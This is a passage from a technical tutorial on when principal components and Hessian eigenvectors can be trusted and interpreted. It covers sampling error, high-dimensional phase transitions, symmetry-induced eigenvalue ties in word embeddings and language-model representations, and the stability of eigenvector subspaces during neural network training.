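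n_eff = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ²)

A million tokens from 1,000 documents of equal length, with ρ = 0.3, count as only 11,000 independent samples. With an eigenvalue ratio of 0.9, this raises the typical angle from 0.5 to 5 degrees. Taking more tokens from the same documents barely helps, because n_eff cannot exceed the number of documents divided by ρ², or about 11,100. Doubling the number of documents would double that limit.

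The correlation also varies from one direction to another. Values along a direction that tracks punctuation change from token to token, so ρ may be close to zero. Values along a direction that tracks the language of the text hardly change within a document, so the effective sample size is close to the number of documents. The token count overstates the effective sample size most for slowly varying properties, which are often the ones researchers most want to interpret.

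### When the dimension rivals the sample size

In thousands of dimensions, the small errors contributed by distant eigenvectors also add up. The standard setting for studying this is the spiked covariance model, in which the population matrix has one signal direction with variance λ and every other direction has noise variance 1. Let γ = d/n be the ratio of dimensions to samples. By the formula above with r = 1/λ, each noise direction adds λ/((λ − 1)²n) to the squared error of the signal eigenvector, so the d − 1 noise directions together add about γλ/(λ − 1)². If d grows in proportion to n, this total does not shrink as more data are collected.

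First-order theory is unreliable once that sum is large, but the exact answer is known in the limit where d and n grow together. Physicists found it with non-rigorous methods, and Nadler (2008), in *Finite Sample Approximation Results for Principal Component Analysis*, derives it with fairly simple linear algebra. If λ is greater than 1 + √γ, then

top sample eigenvalue = λ(1 + γ/(λ − 1))

squared overlap = (1 − γ/(λ − 1)²) / (1 + γ/(λ − 1))

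where the squared overlap is the squared cosine of the angle between the sample eigenvector and the true one. If λ is below 1 + √γ, the overlap is zero and the top sample eigenvalue is the one that pure noise would produce, (1 + √γ)². This abrupt change is called a phase transition. Above the threshold, one minus the squared overlap equals the first-order sum divided by 1 + γ/(λ − 1), the factor by which the sample eigenvalue overshoots λ.

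The noise edge, (1 + √γ)², is the upper limit of the sample eigenvalues that noise alone creates. It can be far above 1, even when every population eigenvalue is 1. With 1,024 samples in 4,096 dimensions, the sample matrix has at most 1,024 nonzero eigenvalues. These have to account for the variance of all 4,096 directions, so they average 4, and they range from 1 to 9. In a smaller example from Johnstone's *High Dimensional Statistical Inference and Random Matrices*, with ten samples in ten dimensions and all true eigenvalues equal to 1, a typical set of sample eigenvalues runs from 0.003 to 3.07.

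The table below takes a signal of variance λ = 5 in d = 4,096 dimensions.

| Samples n | γ | Noise edge | Top sample eigenvalue | Angle from the true direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 16 | 25 | 25 | 90° |
| 1,024 | 4 | 9 | 10 | 52° |
| 4,096 | 1 | 4 | 6.25 | 30° |
| 40,960 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 5.1 | 10° |
| 409,600 | 0.01 | 1.2 | 5.0 | 3° |

With 1,024 samples, the top eigenvalue is clearly separated from the noise eigenvalues. By the formulas that Johnstone reviews, the largest noise eigenvalue varies by only a few hundredths around 9 and the signal eigenvalue by about 0.2 around 10, so the gap would appear in almost every sample. But the top eigenvector is still 52 degrees from the true direction. A visible gap in the sample spectrum can therefore show that a signal exists even when the estimated direction is mostly wrong.

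A second independent sample would reveal the problem. Each sample eigenvector is a mixture of the true direction and a random direction perpendicular to it, and in a high-dimensional space the random parts of two independent samples are almost perpendicular to each other. The cosine between the two sample eigenvectors is therefore about equal to the squared overlap of either one with the true direction, which is 0.375 here. The problem would be missed if the cosine were only compared with chance, because its square is still 576 times the chance baseline of 1/4,096.

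At finite sizes, the transition is not perfectly sharp. As noise increases, the largest noise eigenvalue sometimes exceeds the signal eigenvalue, and the top eigenvector jumps to a random direction. Nadler calls this a "loss of tracking". Noise eigenvalues can also exceed the edge in small samples. In Johnstone's ten-by-ten case, the edge is 4, but pure noise produces a top eigenvalue above 4.25 about 6 per cent of the time.

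Johnstone also describes how the threshold misled economists. In 1989 Stephen Brown simulated stock returns driven by four common factors, with parameters matched to the New York Stock Exchange. With 80 time periods and between 50 and 200 stocks, only the strongest factor, the market as a whole, stood out in the sample eigenvalues. Matthew Harding later explained that the other three factors lay below the phase transition, so their eigenvalues could not rise above those of the noise. Failing to find a gap between the eigenvalues is therefore poor evidence that a direction does not exist.

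Stronger signals bring sample eigenvectors closer to the true ones, but slowly. Shen, Shen and colleagues (2013), in *Surprising Asymptotic Conical Structure in Critical Sample Eigen-Directions*, simulated 200 samples in 10,000 dimensions with three signals, whose variances were 250, 125 and 50 times that of the noise. The predicted angles between the sample and true eigenvectors were about 24, 32 and 45 degrees, and the angles in 100 repetitions fell close to those values. They also analyzed signals with equal eigenvalues, for which the predicted angle is between each sample eigenvector and the subspace spanned by the tied signals. Interpreting the subspace instead of single vectors therefore does not remove this kind of error.

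Extra assumptions can make up for some missing data. If the true eigenvector has only a few large coordinates, an analyst can select promising coordinates first and compute principal components on those alone, a method Johnstone reviews. *James–Stein for the leading eigenvector* describes a correction that, when d is much larger than n, brings the top sample eigenvector closer to the true one with high probability.

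### Dimension is only part of it

The spiked model is pessimistic for data whose variance is concentrated in few directions. Bunea and Xiao (2012), in *On the sample covariance matrix estimator of reduced effective rank population matrices*, measure this concentration by the effective rank, the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest one. They prove that, with high probability and up to a constant, the error E in the sample covariance matrix obeys

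‖E‖ ≤ λ₁ · max(√(r_e ln(dn)/n), r_e ln(dn)/n)

where λ₁ is the largest population eigenvalue and r_e the effective rank. The dimension itself enters only through a logarithm. The signal of variance 5 above gives an effective rank of 820. If the eigenvalues fall off as 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the effective rank stays below 1.7 in any number of dimensions. First-order theory then puts the top eigenvector only 1.7 degrees off with 1,024 samples, compared with 52 degrees in the spiked example.

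Loukas (2017), in *How close are the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the sample and actual covariance matrices?*, treated 6,742 images of the handwritten digit 1, each with 784 pixels, as the full population and drew random subsets of 10 to 1,000 images. Far fewer than 784 images were enough to estimate the first and fourth eigenvectors well. The errors came mainly from sample eigenvectors mixing with true eigenvectors that had similar eigenvalues.

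Later components need more data than the first even when the spectrum falls off quickly. In the example with eigenvalues 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, the tenth eigenvector is about 16 degrees off with the same 1,024 samples. Hauser, Lember and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the Estimation Error of Principal Component Vectors*, give a rule for the order of magnitude required for component i:

n ≈ (λ_i / gap_i) × (sum over j ≠ i of λ_j / |λ_j − λ_i|)

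Hauser and colleagues tested the rule by estimating a covariance matrix from 2,000 daily returns of 800 stocks, taking that matrix as the truth, and simulating Gaussian data from it. Under the rule, the fifth component needed 651 samples and the tenth needed 2,458, and these sample sizes produced cosines of 0.90 and 0.78 with the true eigenvectors. The fifteenth component of a 200-dimensional example needed 131,000 samples, and the cosine was only 0.6. A worst-case bound of the Davis–Kahan type required over a million times as many samples as the rule for the tenth component, so it would have been useless for planning. They call the alignment at the rule's sample size "phenomenally good" because random vectors in 800 dimensions are almost perpendicular. But a cosine of 0.78 is an angle of 39 degrees, which is a weak basis for naming a direction. Doubling the sample raised the cosine to 0.93.

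### Why an elbow is not enough

Analysts often use a scree plot, which shows the sample eigenvalues in descending order, to decide how many components to keep. They look for an elbow, where a steep drop gives way to a gentle slope, and keep everything before it. Bunea and Xiao studied a formal version that keeps every eigenvalue above a threshold. With a suitable threshold, this method locates a jump in the population spectrum, but they show that finding the jump does not identify which sample eigenvectors are accurate.

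Even when the elbow is clear, the eigenvalues before the jump may form a near-degenerate cluster, whose individual axes are arbitrary. Detecting the jump also takes only a gap comparable to the error in the matrix, whereas estimating an eigenvector accurately takes a gap many times larger. Bunea and Xiao therefore supplement the scree plot with a separate rule for the eigenvectors. They prove that the plot alone is enough when the eigenvalues decay as a power of their rank. In a spectrum that follows such a law closely, the size of an eigenvalue determines its distance from its neighbours, so a large eigenvalue comes with a large gap.

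The number of components can also be hard to judge by eye. In a simulation with 21 true factors, *Preprocessing noisy functional data* (2020) finds the elbow of the standard scree plot at 8. *Cross-Validation for Unsupervised Learning* (2009) notes that it is easy to adjust a simulation to make the elbow more pronounced in the wrong place. An alternative is to choose the number by stability. *Determining number of factors under stability considerations* (2024) proves that such a criterion finds the right number under certain conditions, because eigenvectors above the noise concentrate around a cone while those within the noise scatter in all directions. But the cone can be wide, as the 52-degree example shows, so individual directions can be inaccurate even when the count is correct.

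### Uneven noise and heavy tails

Besides independence, the spiked model assumes equal noise variance in every direction. Activations are unlikely to satisfy this, since their variance usually declines gradually over many directions without levelling off. Uneven noise raises the threshold for detecting a signal. Nadler shows that, when d is much larger than n, the leading term of the threshold grows by a factor of √(1 + s²/m²), where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the noise variances.

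Suppose that, in the earlier case with 1,024 samples and λ = 5, half of the noise directions have a variance of 2 and the other half have a variance of 0. The average noise variance is unchanged, but the problem is now equivalent to one with 2,048 dimensions and a noise variance of 2. The threshold rises from 3 to 4.8, the angle between the sample eigenvector and the true one grows from 52 to 77 degrees, and the noise edge moves from 9 to about 11.7. An analyst who assumed the same noise variance in every direction would compare the eigenvalues with 9 and mistake many noise eigenvalues for signals.

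All the error formulas above also assume light tails, meaning that extreme values are very rare. North's √(2/n) is for a Gaussian distribution, which has a kurtosis (a measure of how much extreme values contribute) of 3. For other distributions, the 2 becomes the kurtosis minus 1, so a coordinate with a kurtosis of 30 would need 14.5 times as many samples for the same error bar. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (Feng, 2026) notes that practical data often have heavy tails and outliers that Gaussian models describe poorly. Many language models have a few activation coordinates that take enormous values.

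A single outlier can dominate the top component. In the example with 1,024 samples, a typical vector has a squared length of about 4,100. One vector three times as long contributes a variance of 9 × 4,100/1,024, or about 36, along its own direction, far above the signal's 10. The top eigenvector then mostly describes that one input. Collecting more data helps only if such vectors become a smaller share of the sample, which does not happen if one token in every thousand is extreme. Methods that Feng surveys avoid the problem by centring the data and dividing each vector by its length, so that only its direction matters. For some symmetric distributions this leaves the population eigenvectors unchanged, but in general the top directions may differ from those of the original data.

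## What can be interpreted when symmetry makes eigenvalues equal?

More data usually makes an eigenvector more accurate, but it can't separate eigenvalues that are equal in the population matrix. Symmetry in the data can force eigenvalues to be equal. The subspace spanned by their eigenvectors may then be the most meaningful part of the analysis, even though no single axis within it is meaningful.

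### The circle of months

A word embedding represents a word as a list of numbers, which an algorithm such as word2vec learns from how often words appear near one another. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why the embeddings of the twelve months form a circle. If P_ij is the probability of finding words i and j near each other, and P_i and P_j are the probabilities of the single words, they define a matrix M with entries

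M_ij = (P_ij − P_iP_j) / ½(P_ij + P_iP_j)

An entry is 0 when two words appear together as often as expected by chance. The embeddings are approximately the top eigenvectors of M, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue.

Suppose that the entry for two months depends only on how far apart they are around the year, so that January and February have the same entry as November and December. Each row of the twelve-by-twelve matrix is then the row above it shifted by one place, a pattern that mathematicians call circulant. Let S be the matrix that moves every month forward by one. This move leaves M unchanged, which means that SM = MS. For any eigenvector v with eigenvalue λ, it follows that

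M(Sv) = S(Mv) = λ(Sv)

so the shifted vector Sv is an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue. A yearly wave that peaks in January becomes one that peaks in February. The two waves do not lie on the same line, so their shared eigenvalue belongs to a whole plane.

If m numbers the months and k is the number of cycles per year, the eigenvectors are the waves cos(2πkm/12) and sin(2πkm/12). Both have the eigenvalue

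λ_k = C(0) + C(1) cos(2πk/12) + … + C(11) cos(2πk·11/12)

where C(d) is the entry for months d places apart. Values of k from 1 to 5 give five tied pairs. The other two eigenvectors are the constant vector and the vector that alternates between +1 and −1. A shift changes at most their sign, so symmetry does not tie them to anything.

In the plane for k = 1, the twelve months lie on a circle at 30-degree intervals. Changing the basis changes their coordinates but not their order or spacing. One choice of axes makes the first coordinate run from January to July, and an analyst might label it "winter to summer". Turning the axes by 90 degrees makes it run from April to October, or "spring to autumn". Both directions have the same variance, so there is no reason to treat either one as the first component. Karkada and colleagues therefore state their result only up to rotations and reflections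 within each tied subspace.

They found roughly circulant statistics in Wikipedia, and similar circles in word embeddings and inside the language model Gemma 2 2B. The circle remained even when they set every month–month entry of M to zero and built 1,000-dimensional embeddings for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. Other seasonal words, such as "ski", supply the missing information. In their model, the gaps between the tied pairs grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, whereas the deletion changes only 144 entries. The Davis–Kahan theorem then implies that the plane barely moves.

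Historical years lie along a line instead of a circle, so no shift leaves their matrix unchanged. Karkada and colleagues predict that the eigenvalues for years are all different, so each component has a definite direction. These components also oscillate, although smoothness alone can produce such waves, as a later section explains.

### Chords and stars

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the argument to any finite group of symmetries and to continuous ones such as rotations. A group here is a set of rearrangements that includes every combination of its members and a way to undo each one. By the argument above, applying any of these rearrangements to the entries of an eigenvector gives an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue. The number of tied eigenvalues is therefore at least the number of dimensions needed to hold all the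 rearranged versions. For each group, the possible numbers follow from the dimensions of its irreducible representations, the smallest spaces that the rearrangements map to themselves.

One example is the 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach. The symmetries are transposition, which moves every chord by the same interval, and inversion, which exchanges major and minor chords. The theory predicts planes with equal eigenvalues in which the major chords form one circle and the minor chords another of the same radius. In the leading plane, neighbouring chords of the same type are a fifth apart, forming the circle of fifths. Rotating the axes within a plane changes every chord's coordinates but not the angular offset between the two circles, so that offset is a fact about Bach's harmony.

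Storan and colleagues also tested the symmetry without using eigenvectors. They took the entries of M that the symmetry would make equal and replaced them with their average. The averaged matrix accounted for 82 per cent of the variance among the original entries, and none of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords came close to that figure. Such a test helps distinguish eigenvalues that symmetry makes equal from eigenvalues that happen to be similar.

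If each entry of a matrix depends only on the angle between two points on a sphere, its equal eigenvalues come in groups of three, five, seven and so on. Storan and colleagues looked for these groups in the activations of Mistral Large 2, a language model, for 188 stars and constellations. The first group should have filled three components but was spread over four, because the first component largely separated stars from constellations. They used the true sky positions to find the best-matching three-dimensional subspace within the four components and rotate it to match. The average cosine between the resulting positions and the true ones was 0.92. A search like this can create some agreement by itself, so they repeated it with the objects shuffled, and the cosine fell to 0.12.

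### A tree of organisms

Hierarchies have symmetries too. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, study words that WordNet, a database of word meanings, arranges from general to specific. In their main example, "organism" branches into "plant" and "animal", "plant" into "flower" and "tree", and "animal" into "bird" and "fish". The distance between two words is the number of links between them in the tree. On Wikipedia, the average entry of M falls roughly exponentially with this distance, and their fitted kernel is

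f(distance) = 1.967 × e^(−1.235 × distance)

This gives 0.57 for "plant" and "flower", 0.17 for "flower" and "tree", and 0.01 for "flower" and "bird". The resulting seven-by-seven matrix has the following eigenvalues.

| Component | Eigenvalue | Contrast between words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.47 | none (all seven have the same sign) |
| 2 | 2.71 | plant, flower and tree against animal, bird and fish |
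| 3 and 4 | 1.80 each | flower against tree and bird against fish, in any mixture |
| 5 | 1.73 | mainly organism against the four most specific words |
| 6 | 1.20 | plant, bird and fish against animal, flower and tree |
| 7 | 1.06 | plant and animal against the other five |

Exchanging the plant branch with the animal branch leaves every distance unchanged. It turns the flower–tree contrast into the bird–fish contrast, so these two must have equal eigenvalues. The exchange only reverses the sign of component 2, so that component remains a single direction. Nava and Wyart prove that, for any positive kernel that decreases with distance, the leading component has the same sign on every word and the following components show the main splits of the tree from coarse to fine.

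Components 3 and 4 have equal eigenvalues, so a vector that contrasts flower and bird with tree and fish is as valid an eigenvector as either pure contrast. An analyst who saw only this mixture might look for a property that flowers share with birds but not with trees or fish, and would probably find one.

The tie also depends on which words are on the list. If we add two kinds of bird and two kinds of fish but no kinds of flower or tree, the eigenvalue of the bird–fish contrast rises to 2.71 while that of the flower–tree contrast stays at 1.80. Nava and Wyart test only perfectly balanced hierarchies and treat the irregular ones in WordNet as perturbed versions of these.

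### How noise picks the axes

Real co-occurrence data never follow the kernel exactly. As with the exact ties discussed earlier, even a tiny error determines the basis for the tied subspace. Suppose the flower–tree entry is 0.002 lower than the kernel predicts, the flower–bird entry is 0.004 higher, and all others are exact. Take the flower–tree contrast as the first axis of the tied plane and the bird–fish contrast as the second. In that plane, the error is the matrix with rows (0.002, 0.002) and (0.002, 0). Its top eigenvector lies 32 degrees from the pure flower–tree contrast, so component 3 has entries of roughly 0.6 for flower, −0.6 for tree, 0.4 for bird and −0.4 for fish.

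The two eigenvalues are now 1.804 and 1.799. Software will list the components in a definite order and print their entries to many decimal places, but readers can't tell from this output that two tiny deviations determined the axes.

When the error is only sampling noise, new data give different axes. For Gaussian data with equal variance in every direction, the sample eigenvectors are uniformly random, and Silverstein (1989) discusses a conjecture that something similar holds for other distributions. But some deviations from symmetry are real. Writers may mention flowers with birds more often than with fish because flowers and birds are both found in gardens. Components 3 and 4 would then be similar in a second corpus and pass a stability test, but they would reflect a peculiarity of these four words instead of the hierarchy.

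Eigenvalues that exact symmetry would make equal can differ noticeably in real data, as they do for the months of the year. In a Wikipedia sample of 17 million words, Storan and colleagues found eigenvalues of 2.17 and 1.59 for the yearly pair, and 0.88 and 0.76 for the twice-yearly pair. An analyst who did not expect equal eigenvalues could easily take 2.17 and 1.59 for two separate components. Yet averaging the entries for all pairs of months the same distance apart accounted for 87 per cent of the variance in the matrix. The eigenvalues alone are not enough to tell whether the differences within pairs came from sampling error or from a real unevenness in how people write about months. Comparing the axes from two halves of the corpus would help to distinguish these explanations.

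Noise can also mix a tied subspace with its neighbours. In the organism tree, component 5's eigenvalue is only 0.07 below that of the tied pair, so the cluster version of the Davis–Kahan theorem gives no useful guarantee for the plane of components 3 and 4 unless the error is much smaller than 0.07. The gaps after components 2 and 5 are larger, so the top two or top five components are safer to interpret as a group.

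### Testing subspaces against shuffled words

Nava and Wyart therefore compared subspaces instead of single eigenvectors. They sampled balanced trees of 15 words, up to 5,000 for each root word. In theory, the leading contrasts of the two second-level splits in such a tree have equal eigenvalues, as do those of the four third-level splits. For each tree, they took the top k eigenvectors of the theoretical matrix and of the matrix of inner products between the actual word vectors, and computed the subspace overlap for every k from 1 to 15. Each tree's score is the sum, over all k, of the overlap minus the chance baseline of k/15.

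Some values of k include only some of the eigenvectors that share an eigenvalue. In the seven-word tree, k = 3 keeps only one direction from the tied plane. Even if the theoretical plane matched the one in the data exactly, the directions kept from it could differ by any angle, and their squared cosine would average one half. The expected overlap would then be 5/6 instead of 1. Splitting the plane lowers the score of a correct theory, so it can't explain a positive result.

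Because the chance baseline is easy to beat, Nava and Wyart also shuffled the words in two ways. A global shuffle reassigned vectors across the whole vocabulary. A stricter shuffle kept each tree's 15 vectors but moved them to random positions within the tree. This preserves the eigenvalues and the set of pairwise similarities, and destroys only the match between words and positions.

Word2vec-style embeddings scored above both shuffles, as did the unembedding vectors of Gemma 2B, which the model uses to score each possible next token. Trees of seven words allowed 144 different root words instead of 21, and most of these still beat the stricter shuffle. Activations from the middle layers of Gemma and Llama models also beat the shuffles, but with much weaker alignment. The evidence is therefore stronger for the vectors a model stores for its vocabulary than for the activations it computes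 when it processes a word.

Even strong evidence for a subspace doesn't explain why the model has it. Earlier researchers found that the vector for a specific concept is approximately the vector for its parent concept plus a perpendicular vector. They explained this structure as useful for changing one concept without disturbing another. Nava and Wyart reproduced the pattern with embeddings built from the kernel alone. They conclude that hierarchical geometry can arise from word statistics without any mechanism dedicated to hierarchy.

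### Choosing axes inside a tied subspace

An analyst can safely report any property of a tied subspace that does not change when its axes rotate. These properties include its total variance, the distances and angles between points projected onto it, and the order of the months around their circle. They also include the share of the subspace that lies within a space predicted by a theory. Storan and colleagues put this share at 0.958 for the leading plane of Bach's chords, compared with 0.17 for a random plane.

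An analyst may still want individual axes for a plot or description. In *Rotation of Ill-Defined Principal Components*, Jolliffe (1989) argues that it is best to rotate only groups of components with nearly equal variances, whether or not they are the leading components. In the organism tree, rotating components 3 and 4 together discards nothing that the variances determined, but including component 2 would blur the well-determined split between plants and animals. *Orthogonal simple component analysis* (2011) describes a method by Park that rewards simple axes in a way that favours rotating components with close eigenvalues.

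Because the variances are equal, the analyst needs another criterion to choose the axes. With labels, an analyst can pick the direction in the plane that best separates birds from fish. Without labels, a common choice is varimax, which rotates the axes to make each item's coordinate on each axis either large or close to zero. Within a tied plane like these, this amounts to maximising the sum of the fourth powers of the coordinates. For components 3 and 4 of the organism tree, the sum is 1 when the axes are the pure flower–tree and bird–fish contrasts, and 0.5 when they are equal mixtures, so varimax recovers the pure contrasts. For twelve evenly spaced months on a circle, the sum is the same at every rotation, so the axes that varimax software returns are arbitrary.

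Independent component analysis chooses axes along which the coordinates are statistically independent. It also cannot single out a set of axes when the data are Gaussian with equal variance in every direction, because the coordinates are then independent whichever way the axes point.

Other methods use the coordinates in which the data were recorded. In simulations, *Sparse components distinguish visual pathways & their alignment to neural networks* (2025) mixed sparse components, which are zero for most inputs, and recovered them with a sparse decomposition. Slightly rotating the data's original axes changed the components found by non-negative matrix factorisation, which allows no negative numbers. Principal components stayed the same once the researchers corrected for the rotation. Factorisation can therefore identify axes that variance does not determine, but these axes are informative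 only if the original coordinates, such as the activity of single neurons, are meaningful.

The description should state which rule the analyst used to choose a direction. "We rotated components 3 and 4 to separate birds from fish" is accurate, whereas "the third principal component separates birds from fish" implies that the variance determined a direction that the analyst chose. Nava and Wyart state their choice in their figure captions, which explain that they selected one direction from each tied subspace for display.

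Rotating axes to match labels improves the match even when the labels are random, so the result also needs to be compared with a control fitted the same way. Storan and colleagues rotated each plane of months to fit the theory and found an average cosine of 0.96 between the predicted and actual positions. With the names of the months shuffled, the average was 0.35, which is a better baseline than zero.

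## Do the top Hessian eigenvectors hold still during training?

The Hessian depends on the network's parameters, which training changes at every step. Two Hessians from the same run can have different eigenvectors because they came from different data samples, because the network changed, or both. Treating a top eigenvector as a lasting feature of a network requires telling these causes apart.

### A few outliers above a crowded bulk

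The Hessian of a trained classifier usually has a few large eigenvalues, called outliers, and the rest, called the bulk, are small. *Hessian Surgery* (Vigna and Bontemps, 2026) gives a typical example from ResNet-50, an image network with 23.6 million parameters, trained to sort the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 data set into ten classes. The eight largest eigenvalues were 829, 578, 311, 244, 153, 113, 59 and 21, and the median bulk eigenvalue was about 0.013.

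The number of outliers is usually close to the number of classes, C, or to C − 1, though the exact number can be hard to determine. The ninth eigenvalue was near zero in the run just described, but 56 in another estimate from the same number of images.

Individual bulk eigenvectors are not worth interpreting, because their eigenvalues are too close together. Even if 23.6 million eigenvalues were spread evenly between −1 and 1, neighbouring ones would be less than one ten-millionth apart.

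### Finding eigenvectors without storing the matrix

This network's Hessian has more than 500 trillion entries, too many to write down. But software can compute the product of the Hessian H with any vector v exactly, by differentiating twice:

Hv = ∇(∇L · v)

where L is the loss and ∇ the gradient with respect to the parameters. This takes two backward passes through the network.

The simplest way to find the top eigenvector from Hessian-vector products is power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a random vector by H. Each round multiplies the component along the top eigenvector by λ₁ and the component along the second by λ₂, so after m rounds the second component's size relative to the first has been multiplied by (λ₂/λ₁)ᵐ. Reducing that relative size a thousandfold takes 10 rounds if λ₂/λ₁ is 0.5, about 95 if it is 0.93, and nearly 700 if it is 0.99. Stopping too early leaves a mixture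 of the two eigenvectors that depends on the random starting vector, so two runs on the same matrix can disagree.

The Lanczos algorithm makes better use of the same products by searching the span of v, Hv, H²v and so on for the best approximate eigenvectors. This reduces the problem to a small matrix with nonzero entries only on the diagonal and next to it. Convergence still slows as gaps shrink, but less severely. Vigna and Bontemps needed only ten products, which they attribute to the large gaps between their outliers.

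Rounding errors can also make the Lanczos algorithm find one eigenvector twice. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (Granziol and Juarev, 2026) describes the resulting duplicates, known as ghost eigenvalues. An analyst could easily mistake a ghost pair for a near-degenerate cluster. Vigna and Bontemps guard against ghosts by making each new Lanczos vector perpendicular to all the earlier ones.

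### How far a minibatch moves the eigenvectors

Researchers often compute the Hessian on a small batch of examples, called a minibatch, to save time. Vigna and Bontemps tested the effect of this by comparing estimates from smaller batches with one from 512 images, keeping the network fixed.

| Images | Mean cosine, same rank | Mean cosine, best match | Mean principal angle, top nine | Largest principal angle, top nine |
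|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.29 | 0.52 | 35° | 77° |
| 128 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 24° | 59° |
| 256 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 14° | 44° |

Pairing each eigenvector with its closest counterpart instead of the one at the same rank raised the cosines, so some eigenvectors had swapped ranks. Even after matching, the typical eigenvector from 128 images was about 50 degrees from its counterpart, while the principal angles between the nine-dimensional subspaces averaged 24 degrees. The true disagreement is probably larger, because the smaller batches were subsets of the larger ones. For example, half of the 512 reference images were also in the batch of 256.

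The size of the difference between the two matrices helps explain the poor agreement. The top eigenvalue was 640 with 128 images and 522 with 512, so by Weyl's inequality the matrices differ by at least 118 in operator norm. The second and third eigenvalues of the reference were only 34 apart, and the ninth was only 43 above zero. Both figures are smaller than 118, so the Davis–Kahan theorem gives no guarantee for those two eigenvectors or for the nine-dimensional subspace.

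Vigna and Bontemps use the top eigenvectors to shift accuracy from a network's strong classes to its weak ones. Their method searches over all combinations of nine eigenvectors and recomputes them each round, so rotations within the subspace do little harm. Rotations matter more for their descriptions of single eigenvectors. In one run, moving along the fourth eigenvector raised accuracy on cats and lowered it on dogs, but with another minibatch the same effects might have been split differently among the nine.

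### The top subspace during training

Gur-Ari and colleagues avoided minibatch noise by computing the Hessian on the entire training set. They trained a fully connected network on MNIST and two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. Both data sets have ten classes. The subspace of the top ten eigenvectors after about 100 training steps overlapped substantially with the top-ten subspace from much later in training. The overlap for the next ten eigenvectors soon disappeared.

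They also varied the dimension of the subspace. The average overlap stayed roughly constant up to nine dimensions and fell steadily from ten onwards, which suggested that the stable subspace has C − 1 dimensions rather than C. Fernandez and colleagues also observed that the top Hessian eigenspaces settle early in training.

Liao and Kyrillidis (2026), in *Understanding the Subspace Stabilization of the Hessian and Gradient Covariance Matrix*, point out that high overlap can simply mean that the network has barely changed. If θ and θ′ are the parameters at two checkpoints, which are saved copies of the network, and the Hessian varies smoothly, the Davis–Kahan theorem gives

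overlap ≥ 1 − c‖θ − θ′‖²

where c depends on the eigengap and on how fast the Hessian can change. A small enough learning rate, the factor that sets the size of each training step, pushes the overlap between consecutive checkpoints as close to 1 as one likes.

For example, suppose every principal angle between the subspaces at consecutive checkpoints is 5 degrees. Their overlap is then high, at 0.992. But if the subspace keeps turning in the same direction, it is perpendicular to its starting position after 18 checkpoints.

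To correct for this, Liao and Kyrillidis divide the change in the subspace by the change in the parameters:

instability = √(1 − overlap) / ‖θ − θ′‖

In the example, saving checkpoints ten times as often raises the overlap to 0.99992 but barely changes the instability, because the turn and the parameter change both shrink tenfold. The numerator of the instability can't exceed 1, though, so a large enough parameter change makes the instability small even if the subspace has turned completely. Liao and Kyrillidis therefore require both a high overlap and a low instability. The instability also depends on the scale of the parameters, so no single threshold separates stable from unstable subspaces in every network, and comparisons are safest within one network.

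The objection applies less to the 2018 results than to overlap between consecutive checkpoints. Gur-Ari and colleagues compared steps far apart, and the next ten eigenvectors drifted more than the top ones over the same parameter change. A small parameter change alone can't explain that difference.

### Nine stable dimensions, and a network with none

Liao and Kyrillidis trained three small networks with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a random minibatch:

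| Network | Training images | Steps | Steps between checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, two hidden layers | 10,000 from MNIST | 5,000 | 100 |
| Convolutional, two layers | 5,000 from CIFAR-10 | 12,000 | 300 |
| Convolutional, three layers, with batch normalisation | 5,000 from CIFAR-10 | 6,000 | 300 |

They repeated each experiment four times from new random starting values and followed the top 5, 9, 10, 15 and 20 eigenvectors. In the first two networks, consecutive overlap was nearly perfect for every subspace size except the top five in the convolutional network. Only the nine-dimensional subspace had consistently low instability, although even the 20-dimensional one looked stable by overlap alone.

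We would expect this from perturbation theory, because the large gap between eigenvalues comes after the ninth. A cut after the fifth eigenvector separates outliers that can trade places with one another, and a cut after the tenth or later includes directions from the bulk.

In the third network, consecutive overlap was again close to 1, but the instability measure showed that even the nine-dimensional subspace was unstable. The spectrum had no clear gap between outliers and bulk. Batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's signals using the mean and variance of the current batch, may be responsible, but this network also had an extra layer, so the experiment does not isolate the cause. The top subspace of Gur-Ari and colleagues' ResNet-18, a design that normally includes batch normalisation, kept its overlap over long intervals.

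### Why the number of classes matters

Liao and Kyrillidis trace the nine dimensions to a related matrix, the gradient covariance. Let g_i be the gradient of the loss on example i and g the average over all n examples. The gradient covariance is

Σ = (1/n) × the sum over i of (g_i − g)(g_i − g)ᵀ

In the first two networks, its top nine eigenvectors spanned almost the same subspace as the Hessian's, and this subspace was stable too. The subspaces are similar because, for the usual classification loss, the main part of the Hessian is also an average of products of gradients, but with labels drawn from the network's predictions instead of the data.

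The covariance splits into variation within classes and variation between them. If g_c is the average gradient for class c and n_c the number of examples in it, the between-class part is

Σ_between = the sum over c of (n_c/n)(g_c − g)(g_c − g)ᵀ

The vectors g_c − g, weighted by class size, add up to zero, so ten of them span at most nine dimensions. In the two stable networks, this span overlapped almost perfectly with the top nine eigenvectors of Σ throughout training. In the unstable network, its overlap with the top nine eigenvectors of the Hessian was only about 0.6.

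This gives the subspace a fairly clear meaning, since it contains the parameter changes that would affect the loss on one class differently from the others. The individual eigenvectors don't get a meaning from this. If the ten classes were interchangeable, symmetry would make all nine outlier eigenvalues equal, and the choice of eigenvectors within the subspace would be arbitrary. Gur-Ari and colleagues' simplified two-class model has such a tie between its two nonzero eigenvalues.

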